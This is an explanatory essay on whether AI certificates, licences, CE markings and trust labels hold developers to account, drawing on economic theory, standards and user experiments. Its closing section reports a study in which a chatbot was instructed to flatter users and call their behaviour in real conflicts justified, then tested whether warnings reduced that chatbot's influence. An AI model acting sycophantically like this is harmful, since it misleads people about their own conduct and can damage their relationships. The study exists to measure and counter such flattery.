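# Do Certification Labels, Licences and Professional Sign-off Hold AI Developers to Account?

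## What are certification, licensing and professional sign-off meant to achieve?

Certification, licensing and professional sign-off are ways to vouch for something that people rely on but cannot easily check themselves. In certification, an independent body confirms that a product, an organisation or a person meets a stated standard. A licence is official permission that a person needs to practise or a company needs to sell a product. In professional sign-off, a named and qualified person approves a piece of work, and can be sued or lose the right to practise for approving it wrongly. Doctors need licences, engineers sign off the drawings for bridges, and auditors sign off company accounts. Governments, standards bodies and companies now offer or propose the same tools for artificial intelligence (AI). The tools are meant to ensure that a developer who builds a system carelessly, or misdescribes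 it, loses sales, permission or money.

### What the buyer cannot see

A hospital considering buying an AI system can have its staff try it for an afternoon to learn whether the answers are fast and readable. The trial will not show them how the developer tested the system, what happened in the tests that went badly, or how well the company guards patient data. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading developers. It argues that public information rarely shows the conditions under which a company ran an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

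Some of these hidden qualities are harder to detect than others. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "credence attributes" for qualities that show up only as trends over many observations. Bias is an example, since one applicant whom a system turns down for a loan cannot tell whether it is biased, but an outside organisation that collects thousands of its decisions can. "Potemkin attributes" are qualities that outsiders cannot identify at all, because the company holds the evidence. One example is how extensively a developer tested its system before release, which can be established only with access to the company.

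Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard account of what such a gap does to a market. In its model, used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows *x*. If the price is 1, owners who value their cars at more than 1 keep them. The average car on sale then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.8, owners withdraw the better remaining cars, and the average car on sale is worth only 0.6 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average car on sale is worth only three quarters of *p* to buyers, so nobody trades, even though buyers value each car more than its owner does.

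The market for AI has not collapsed like this, presumably because buyers can see much of what they are paying for. But developers have less incentive to invest in the qualities buyers can't see. A developer that spends six months on security testing will struggle to charge for that work if customers can't distinguish the developer from a rival that merely claims to have done the same.

Voluntary disclosure by careful developers has not solved this problem, although in theory it could. The best seller has every reason to disclose, the next best must then disclose to avoid being grouped with worse ones, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this "unraveling", and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, asks why sellers do not behave this way in practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers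 out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and the index suggests that these firms want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. The scores partly reflect how much effort each company put into dealing with the index, and they measure disclosure rather than safety, but they are still not what unraveling would produce. More publishing would also only help so much, since Brundage and colleagues think some of the relevant details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret, so someone has to inspect them directly and report the findings.

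Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the lemons problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. But a particular licence may still be a bad idea. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger modelled markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. He found that the lemons problem is general in these markets, and that a minimum quality standard may or may not leave society better off.

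### When a certificate carries information

If a careless developer can get a certificate as easily as a careful one, the certificate is worthless to the buyer. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyses a closely related case, in which an employer uses education to tell job applicants apart. In its example, some workers produce 1 for the employer and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell which is which. Reaching a level of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level *y*\*, and 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers will not study to that level if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2, and education then sorts the workers perfectly, even though in this example it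 does not make them more productive. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

For an AI certificate, this means the fee matters less than how much harder it is to pass for a developer that hasn't tested its models thoroughly. A developer that has should pass with little extra work, while one that hasn't should face months of fixing problems or be refused. A scheme that requires only a completed form and a payment takes about the same money and effort for both.

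Signalling can also leave everyone worse off in Spence's example. Any hurdle between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well, so the hurdle may settle higher than necessary, and the productive workers bear the extra cost. Without a signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is 2 − *q* if *q* is the share of less productive workers. When *q* is below one half, that average exceeds 1.5. With the signal, productive workers keep less than 1.5 after the cost of studying and less productive workers get 1, so both groups are worse off. Certificates for AI could have the same effect if most developers were already careful. The case for them is stronger where careless developers are common, or where a bad system injures people who had no part in the sale, a harm that Spence's model leaves out.

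### What is vouched for, and by whom

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish an official vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something, such as a product, process, person, organisation or claim, meets specified requirements. These are easily confused, but a company with exemplary procedures and highly qualified engineers can still release a bad model. Many certificates rest on a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes and sets no performance level for its products, so a buyer can't treat such a certificate as a judgment of the product.

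The law treats certificates and licences for people differently. *Reforming Occupational Licensing Policies* (Kleiner, 2015) gives the Chartered Financial Analyst as an example of certification. Anyone may sell financial advice, but only those who have passed the programme and its exam may use that title. Licensing is stricter, since a doctor without a licence may not practise at all. Fewer than 5 percent of US workers needed a state licence in the early 1950s, and almost 29 percent did by 2008.

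Assessments also differ in who carries them out. In the ISO/IEC scheme, a first party is whoever provides or is the thing being assessed. A second party has an interest in using it, as a customer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using it. A consultant who carries out an internal audit on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. The scheme defines independence in terms of control and authority and does not mention payment, so a laboratory that the developer picks and pays can qualify as a third party.

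An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, and it can come from the developer, a named professional or an outside auditor. Self-attestation is when developers attest to their own work. Cihon and colleagues call this "self-certification", though ISO/IEC would call it a declaration and reserve the word "certification" for third parties. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifying body or auditor is competent to do the work.

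Certification under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of software and devices, involves three parties. The vendor sets out in writing the security requirements its product should meet and assembles evidence that it meets them. A private testing laboratory checks the evidence against the requirements, runs its own tests and searches for vulnerabilities. An overseer monitors the laboratories and tries to keep them consistent with one another. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues describe this process in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), for which they interviewed 18 experts on Common Criteria and on DO-178C, the equivalent for aircraft software.

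Buyers seldom read this paperwork, but they may see a label, a mark that sums up the result of a certification or rating, such as the Energy Star on a refrigerator. These labels differ from the "made by AI" notices that became mandatory in the European Union on 2 August 2026. Those notices tell people that they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake, as the European Commission explained in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but they do not assess the system's quality.

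### Three ways to hold a developer to account

A certificate can work by informing buyers, so that developers who meet the standard get credit for it and those who fall short lose business, without new legislation. Cihon and colleagues note that voluntary schemes can succeed where customers want what the certificate attests. AI poses a difficulty because many of the people a system affects are not its customers. A job applicant, for example, has no say in which screening software the employer buys.

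A licence keeps out bad products or unqualified people, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. It also keeps out some people who would have done no harm, and it raises prices. Kleiner cites research in which harder licensing exams for dentists made basic dental work more expensive without improving patients' teeth. Compliance tends to be higher when a scheme is compulsory, according to the management research that Cihon and colleagues review, though voluntary schemes are sometimes more cost-effective.

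Professional sign-off and other signed attestations work through penalties. They give a court or a disciplinary board a name and a specific statement to test. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity provides no legal guarantee of its own, so a statute, contract or professional code has to attach consequences to a false one. The law can also protect a company because it met a stated standard. This protection, called a safe harbour, was among the things Ferreira and colleagues found people expected from software certification. The same certificate can expose a developer to a lawsuit or protect it from one, depending on how lawmakers draft the rules around it.

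### The chain that has to hold

Whichever of these a scheme relies on, five things have to go right. The standard must measure something that matters. The check must find the products, companies or people that fall short of the standard. The certifier must refuse to certify them, or withdraw the certificate later. Somebody must act on the result, and developers must change what they do because of it. If any of these fails, the scheme can carry on without achieving anything. Evidence that one step works also provides little evidence about the others. For example, an experiment can show that shoppers trust a label without showing whether the label is reliable.

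We can judge whether a standard measures the right thing by checking whether systems that meet it have fewer accidents, security breaches or wrong decisions than comparable systems that do not. Cihon and colleagues use the term "means-ends decoupling" for cases where meeting a standard does not achieve its purpose. They imagine a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents the population well, which leaves certified systems behind when better datasets appear. A standard can also be too narrow. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from tests of a model by itself, because the danger may lie in weak information security or in a system that the company uses only internally. Outcome data for AI will take time to collect, since the most serious failures are rare and the products are new.

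Researchers can test whether certification works by retesting certified products, sending the same product to two laboratories, or planting a known fault to see who notices. Such tests would expose what Cihon and colleagues call "symbol-substance decoupling", where the certificate misdescribes the thing it certifies. There is reason to expect some decoupling. Under Common Criteria, evaluators must decide whether a design is an "accurate and complete instantiation" of the security requirements, wording that Ferreira and colleagues think leaves much room for interpretation. For the most capable AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. As of January 2026, they placed the best current practice at the lowest level and regarded the top two as not yet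 feasible.

Refusals and withdrawals leave records that can help to test this link, but the records are hard to interpret. If a scheme has never refused anyone, perhaps only good developers applied, or the assessors helped applicants to fix their problems before the formal decision, or the scheme approves applicants whether or not they meet its standard. Retests of certified products can help to tell these cases apart. Withdrawal matters more for AI than for most goods because developers keep altering their systems, and an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

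Who has to act on the result depends on the scheme. Buyers have to act on a label, and the best evidence of whether they do comes from experiments that show the label to some buyers at random and record what each group purchases. Surveys in which people say they would prefer a certified product are much weaker evidence. Regulators have to enforce a licence, so the relevant evidence is inspections, fines and bans. For professional sign-off, it is lawsuits and disciplinary cases. Large purchasers and insurers can also act by refusing to deal with a developer that has no certificate.

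How developers respond is the hardest link to establish, because it requires comparing what they did with what they would have done anyway. Cihon and colleagues are fairly optimistic, citing studies of ISO 14001, a management-system standard for environmental practice. In those studies, certified firms were more likely to have the practices in place, and firms with the practices had better environmental performance. Both findings are correlations, and some of the same literature finds that firms with higher revenues adopt certification more thoroughly, so money may account for part of the good performance. Adverse selection, where firms with the most to hide are the keenest to get certified, would bias the results in the opposite direction and could make a useful scheme look worthless. Tracking the same firms before and after certification, alongside similar firms that never applied, removes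 some of this distortion, but not the part caused by firms applying just when they had already decided to improve.

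## Which AI certificates exist, and what does each one check?

The AI certificates available at the end of 2026 cover either an organisation or a product. The best-known certificate for organisations is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. For products, the European Union's AI Act will require a conformity assessment and a CE marking from December 2027, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Manufacturers already put the CE marking on toys and medical devices sold in the EU. Several private bodies also offer voluntary certificates for AI products.

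A hypothetical case makes the differences between certificates easier to see. A company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Nobody has noticed that it ranks women below equally qualified men. An employer considering buying the tool wants to know whether a certificate would rule out a fault like this.

### ISO/IEC 42001: how the company is run

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which KPMG (2025) describes as a set of policies, processes and controls for how an organisation designs, develops, deploys and uses AI. A company that wants the certificate has to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself, and have its management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as those on data quality and event logs. The company adopts the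 controls it needs to address its risks and records why it left out the rest.

The maker of the ranking tool would first decide which of its activities the certificate should cover, then hire a certification body. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, the audit has two stages. First, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. Then they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the procedures. They might ask who approved the latest release of the tool and what the risk assessment said about discrimination. The company must correct any serious failing before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the years between full audits. The certification body can suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails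 to meet the standard or refuses the surveillance audits, and can withdraw it if the company does not fix the problem.

General rules like these do not ensure that an auditor knows anything about AI, so in July 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). Accreditors can use it to judge those bodies. Some certificates are older than these requirements. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, and its first surveillance audit a year later produced no findings.

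The AWS certificate covers only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Buyers can't rely on it for other AWS services, so they should read the scope. Bedrock also gives customers access to models that other companies built, and the certificate covers how AWS runs the service, not how those models behave.

The auditors would not run applications through the ranking tool and compare the results for men and women. They might find the fault indirectly, if the company's own tests had recorded it and nobody had acted. But if the company had tested for bias badly and found none, its paperwork would be in order. The standard also lets the company decide how much risk to accept.

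So the employer could infer that, within the stated scope, an outsider found a working system for identifying and handling risks. This is useful because a company with such a system should at least have someone whose job is to handle complaints about bias. The employer could not infer from the certificate that the ranking is fair or accurate, or that the tool is better than an uncertified rival.

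Certified companies do not always make clear what their certificate covers. Genesys, a customer-service software company, explains its certificate on a page titled *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, which refers to controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". A buyer in a hurry could read that as a statement about results. The standard is also open to organisations that use AI without building it. KPMG Canada (2026), a consultancy, announced its certificate in August 2026 and said that the process had given it practical experience to share with clients facing the same questions.

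### Who assesses a product under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's conformity assessment examines the product itself, but in most cases the company that makes the product carries it out. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used in one of eight listed areas, or if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a guide to the relevant provision, explains that in seven of the eight areas, providers (the companies that develop systems and put them on the market) assess their own systems without an outside body. The seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

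The eighth area is biometrics, which includes recognising faces at a distance and inferring emotions. Here a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet a law, so a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Other providers need a notified body, which is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

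For regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the provider follows the product's existing assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some of these procedures let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, manufacturers keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

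General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, need no CE marking of their own. Their developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards give developers a presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for these models.

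None of the requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the eight listed areas, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It also removed machinery from this procedure and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

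The rules were delayed mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. One harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. So if the rules applied today, a provider of face-recognition software could not use the self-assessment route.

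Assessors may be in short supply too. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that the procedures for designating these bodies under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. As a stopgap, the amended Act lets bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

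### The ranking tool gets its CE marking

Recruitment software falls under employment, so the maker of the ranking tool would do the assessment alone. A provider in a listed area can sometimes conclude that its system is not high-risk, but it must then document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people, such as a tool that ranks candidates, do not qualify for this exception.

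The company would first check that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements. It would then use the technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies with the rules on matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Finally, it would check that how it developed the tool and how it plans to monitor it after sale match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, which gives the signatory's name and function, and attaches the CE marking, digitally if necessary. It also registers the tool in an EU database and must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. No outside body issues a certificate, so there is none to expire or be withdrawn. A substantial modification, however, requires a new assessment.

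If the company is honest and competent, this procedure is more likely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to reveal the fault. The documentation must cover the tool's accuracy for the groups it is meant to be used on and any potentially discriminatory impacts, and it must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. But the company chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, and the harmonised standards that might fill in the detail are mostly unfinished.

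The employer could infer from the CE marking that the company has accepted legal responsibility for its claim that the tool meets the Act, and that regulators can demand the evidence. This gives the company more reason to be careful than a voluntary promise would. But the employer could not infer that anyone outside the company had examined the tool. Products assessed by a notified body carry the same mark, followed by the body's identification number, and many buyers will probably not know to look for the number.

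The employer will not learn much from a missing mark either, at least for some years. If the company puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the new rules will apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The employer would learn more if the Act required a notified body for recruitment tools. The notified body reviews the quality-management system and the documentation, can access the training and test data, and may demand further evidence or tests. Its certificate lasts up to four years for systems in the listed areas and up to five for regulated products, as the European Commission's *Article 44* explains. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.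 It must also report refusals and withdrawals to the authority that oversees it and to the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a company that fails with one body to get a certificate from another.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other six areas without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

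### Voluntary certificates for products

For now, an employer who wants an outsider to have examined the ranking tool itself must rely on voluntary schemes. One of the more technical is TRUSTED AI, developed by TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the testing company TÜV Austria, a software research centre in Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. TRUSTIFAI says in a press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), that the scheme checks whether a system is good enough for a defined use. The assessment covers performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development and data protection. A company can begin with an initial review, followed by a gap analysis and technical inspections, and finish with certification by TÜV Austria.

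Those inspections could catch the fault if they included a comparison of how the ranking tool treats men and women. The employer would need to see the test report to know whether they did. The employer should also note that the joint venture helps companies prepare for a certificate that one of its own partners awards.

Know Center, an Austrian research company, awards a seal called Trustworthy AI to tools, services, systems and models. Its experts review the application against a guideline, and the applicant commits to regular self-assessments. The criteria include data protection, fairness, human oversight, economic viability, sustainability and "digital humanism". Because a single seal covers such different qualities, the employer can't tell from it how the tool did on fairness. The scheme also requires an assessment during a research or prototype phase, and the version on sale may have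 changed since then.

Other certificates are narrower. Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation, certifies that a company had consent to use its generative model's training material. This may matter a great deal to a musician or a publisher, but the certificate does not check whether the model is accurate or biased. CertifAIEd, from the engineers' association IEEE, uses criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, so it is closer to what the employer needs. Some industries are setting up their own schemes. ABC, which audits circulation figures for British media, announced a partnership in October 2026 to offer an ethical AI certificate to media and advertising organisations.

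| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides | How they check | Duration and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI, within a stated scope | Certification body | Documents, interviews, samples of records | Three years, with yearly surveillance; withdrawn if serious failings persist |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | A high-risk system, including recruitment tools | The provider | Its own review of its processes and documentation | No certificate; new assessment after a substantial modification |
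| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Some biometric systems and regulated products | Notified body, or a public regulator for some authorities' biometric systems | Documents, access to data, further tests if needed | Up to four or five years; withdrawn if the system no longer complies |
| TRUSTED AI | A system for a defined use | TÜV Austria | Gap analysis, technical inspection | No term given in the announcement |
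| Know Center seal | A tool, service, system or model | Know Center | Expert review, self-monitoring | 24 months; withdrawn if quality standards lapse |

### How many certificates there are

Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual survey of certificates, does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among the 16 standards it lists. It gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. Announcements from companies such as AWS and KPMG Canada prove that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist, but not how common they are or how many applicants failed.

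Among the voluntary product schemes, TRUSTIFAI says it has applied its method in "numerous" projects but doesn't say how many ended in a certificate, and Know Center's description of its seal gives no number. Fairly Trained had certified nine companies when it launched in January 2024.

Without such figures, the employer can't tell whether a developer that has no certificate is unusual or has simply not applied, like most others.

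## Do labels change what users believe and do?

A certificate can win customers for a careful developer only if people respond to it. In several experiments, people who saw a certification label on an AI system said they trusted the system more and were more willing to use it. Two other experiments found little or no effect. Most of this research measures only what people say they would do with invented products, so it can't establish whether the extra trust was deserved.

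### Labels that raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland whose ages and genders matched the census. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each use and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss mark for digital services, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label.

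Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61 for high-stakes uses and from 72 to 76 for low-stakes ones. The changes ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small to medium.

The survey had no comparison group that rated the product twice without hearing about the label. This matters because anyone who rates a product, reads about its label and then rates it again can guess which answer the researchers hope for. The Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation behind the label, also paid 2,500 francs towards the survey, although the researchers say they designed and analysed it independently.

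*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the first problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob, similar to the ranking tool in the earlier example, decides who gets an interview. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how competent MyJob was, how much they trusted its goodwill and integrity, and how strongly they intended to use systems like it.

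In the first study, with 128 people recruited largely through social media, the label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points and intention to use it by 1.10. A second study, with 232 people recruited the same way, found effects about twice as large. It also tested a fuller label listing seven European principles for trustworthy AI. That version raised trust in competence by 2.63 points, compared with 2.06 for the plain one.

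The third study deserves the most weight because its 846 participants approximated the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Its effects were much smaller, even though it used the fuller label. People who saw the label rated the system's competence at 5.06 on average, compared with 4.27 for those who didn't. Their average intention to use the system was 4.04, compared with 3.40. The label worked about as well for music recommendations as for hiring.

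Even these figures probably overstate what a label would do in practice. Participants who saw it also read a paragraph explaining that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. In the third study, everyone else read that the system "has not received a certification label". Part of the gap may come from participants marking down that system, and in practice companies rarely announce that they lack a certificate. An intention to use MyJob also means little when applicants have no choice about using it.

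### What people make of a missing label

De Almeida and colleagues also asked participants in the third study to rate a second system, which never carried a label. Participants who had seen a label on the first system rated the second one's competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label, and were less inclined to use it by about 0.3 points. So when one company is certified, its uncertified rivals might lose some business, including those that are just as careful but haven't applied.

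In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) found that participants rated products with no label about the same as products labelled as having intermediate trustworthiness. She showed 100 people from Germany and Austria invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had no label, and others had a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose with the level on the label, as did the amount participants were willing to pay.

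The statistical evidence that the colours mattered was very strong, but partly because each participant saw every colour several times and the products had little else to tell them apart. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so participants were responding to the label alone. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI responded more strongly to both green and red.

De Almeida and colleagues told participants that the second system had no certificate, whereas Pfeuffer left the label off, as a shop would. Unraveling depends on buyers assuming the worst about sellers who don't disclose, and Pfeuffer's participants did not assume this. If buyers behave like them, a developer that expects a red light does better by not applying for a label.

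Pfeuffer concludes that labels with several levels should be compulsory, which would stop weak developers from going unlabelled to avoid a low rating. But someone would have to decide what separates yellow from green, and Pfeuffer left this open in her experiment because she thinks sufficiently objective criteria don't exist yet. An ordinary certificate avoids the problem of grading, but Scharowski and colleagues point out that when a voluntary label is missing, nobody can tell whether the product failed the audit or never had one.

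### Labels that made little difference

In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. But those participants may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that a better-known issuer would have raised trust among the rest. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood this kind least.

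*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative null result, because it asked people to commit a hypothetical sum of money. The 520 participants imagined inheriting €100,000 (the abstract mistakenly gives €10,000) and chose how much of it to give an online bank's financial adviser to invest. One group's adviser was an AI system, with no information about its quality. A second group was told that TÜV, a German testing organisation, had certified the system. A third was told that the bank had formally verified it, which means that a mathematical proof guarantees some aspect of its behaviour for every possible input. A fourth group had a human adviser.

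| Adviser | Average sum invested | Median sum invested | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| AI, formally verified | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

Chance could easily have produced the differences between the three AI groups, both for trust and for money. Tausch and colleagues nonetheless see a strong hint of an effect in the verified group's higher median. I would not give that median much weight, because people tended to choose round numbers, and when answers cluster, a few people can shift the median a long way. The averages differ by only about €4,300, while individual answers typically varied by about €31,000.

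The experiment still can't rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and spread suggests that certification could have changed the average investment by anything from a decrease of about €5,000 to an increase of about €10,000, and an extra €10,000 per customer would matter to a bank.

Verification did increase people's sense that they understood how the adviser worked. On average, they rated their own understanding 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 in the group that had no information. Nobody tested whether they actually understood it better.

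Participants then learned how their investment had performed over five imaginary years. Half had gained 10 percent a year and half had lost 3 percent. Those who gained then trusted their adviser more than those who lost, by 1.25 standard deviations, although the text partly attributed the result to the market. This single outcome, which may have been mostly luck, affected trust far more than a certificate or a mathematical proof did.

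### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that participants read different descriptions. De Almeida and colleagues described a system that experts had found trustworthy. Tausch and colleagues told the second group that TÜV had checked the adviser's standards and processes, but that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". The caveat is true of many certificates, including those based on management-system standards. If it explains the missing effect, certificates raise trust partly because people assume they cover more than they do. An experiment that showed the same label with and without the caveat would settle this fairly cheaply.

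Who issues a label probably matters too, but it can't explain all the results. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49 percent of people named the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and only 5 percent a company. People who use AI at work may be less particular about the issuer. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners about labels showing a model's accuracy and energy use. The practitioners cared whether whoever was responsible for the label was credible, but were divided on whether developers could certify themselves. One called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Yet TÜV is a very well-known certifier in Germany, and its name gave the adviser in Tausch and colleagues' experiment little benefit. De Almeida and colleagues got their results with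 a foundation they didn't name.

Researchers have also proposed a "trust tipping point", an idea from work on website seals. As Tausch and colleagues describe it, a label raises trust in a system that people don't yet trust much, but adds nothing once trust has passed a certain threshold. In Fischer and colleagues' version, labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and do little at either extreme. The most dubious products would have the most to gain from a label only under the first version.

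Neither version fits the AI experiments very well. Scharowski and colleagues found larger gains for high-stakes uses, where trust started at 49 out of 100, compared with 67 for low-stakes uses. But the low-stakes ratings also had less room to rise. De Almeida and colleagues found no such difference, although their participants had slightly less faith in the competence of the high-stakes systems. And trust in the uncertified AI adviser averaged 3.16 out of 5, which left room for a certificate to raise it.

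A label's effect may also depend on how much else people have to look at. The Swiss survey drew participants' attention to the label and then asked for new ratings. Participants in the investment experiment, whose situation was closer to a real buyer's, chatted with the adviser, saw a proposed portfolio and chose how much to invest, so some may have barely noticed the certificate.

### Choices with consequences

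The best evidence on real purchases comes from online shopping rather than AI. In *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (2013), Özpolat, Gao and colleagues analysed a randomised experiment covering 9,098 visits to a retailer's website. Visitors who saw a seal from an outside company were more likely to buy than those who did not. The seal helped more with new customers than with returning ones. This fits the first version of the tipping point, since returning customers already know whether the shop delivers.

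So a seal can change how people spend their own money. But shoppers are worried about something fairly simple, whether the goods will arrive and their card details will be safe. An employer who wants to know whether a ranking tool is fair has a harder question, and may have a purchasing department that reads the audit report. The shopping experiment also can't show whether the sites with seals deserved the extra business.

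The closest thing to a market test of labels for AI is a study of documentation. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, and many models there come with a "model card" that describes their training, intended uses and limitations. For *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and downloads then rose moderately. These were real choices, mostly by people who know something about AI, but no independent body vouches for a model card as one would for a certificate. A good card also makes a model easier to use, which could increase downloads without any change in trust.

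Downloads and purchases show that people chose a product, but not how far they relied on it afterwards. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this later stage in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, using warnings instead of certificates. Sycophantic AI flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group was told that the chatbot was AI, and the second that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third group saw the second group's warning plus a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

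The plain notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made them slightly less likely to say they would use it again. People accepted that the chatbot might be flattering them, but the warnings did not reliably change how strongly they believed they had been in the right in the quarrel, or whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

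The result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The data are compatible with the stronger warnings having caused a drop of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right. The outcomes were also self-reported, so we don't know who actually apologised. Still, any effect on people's judgment was small, even though the warning stayed on the screen during the whole conversation.

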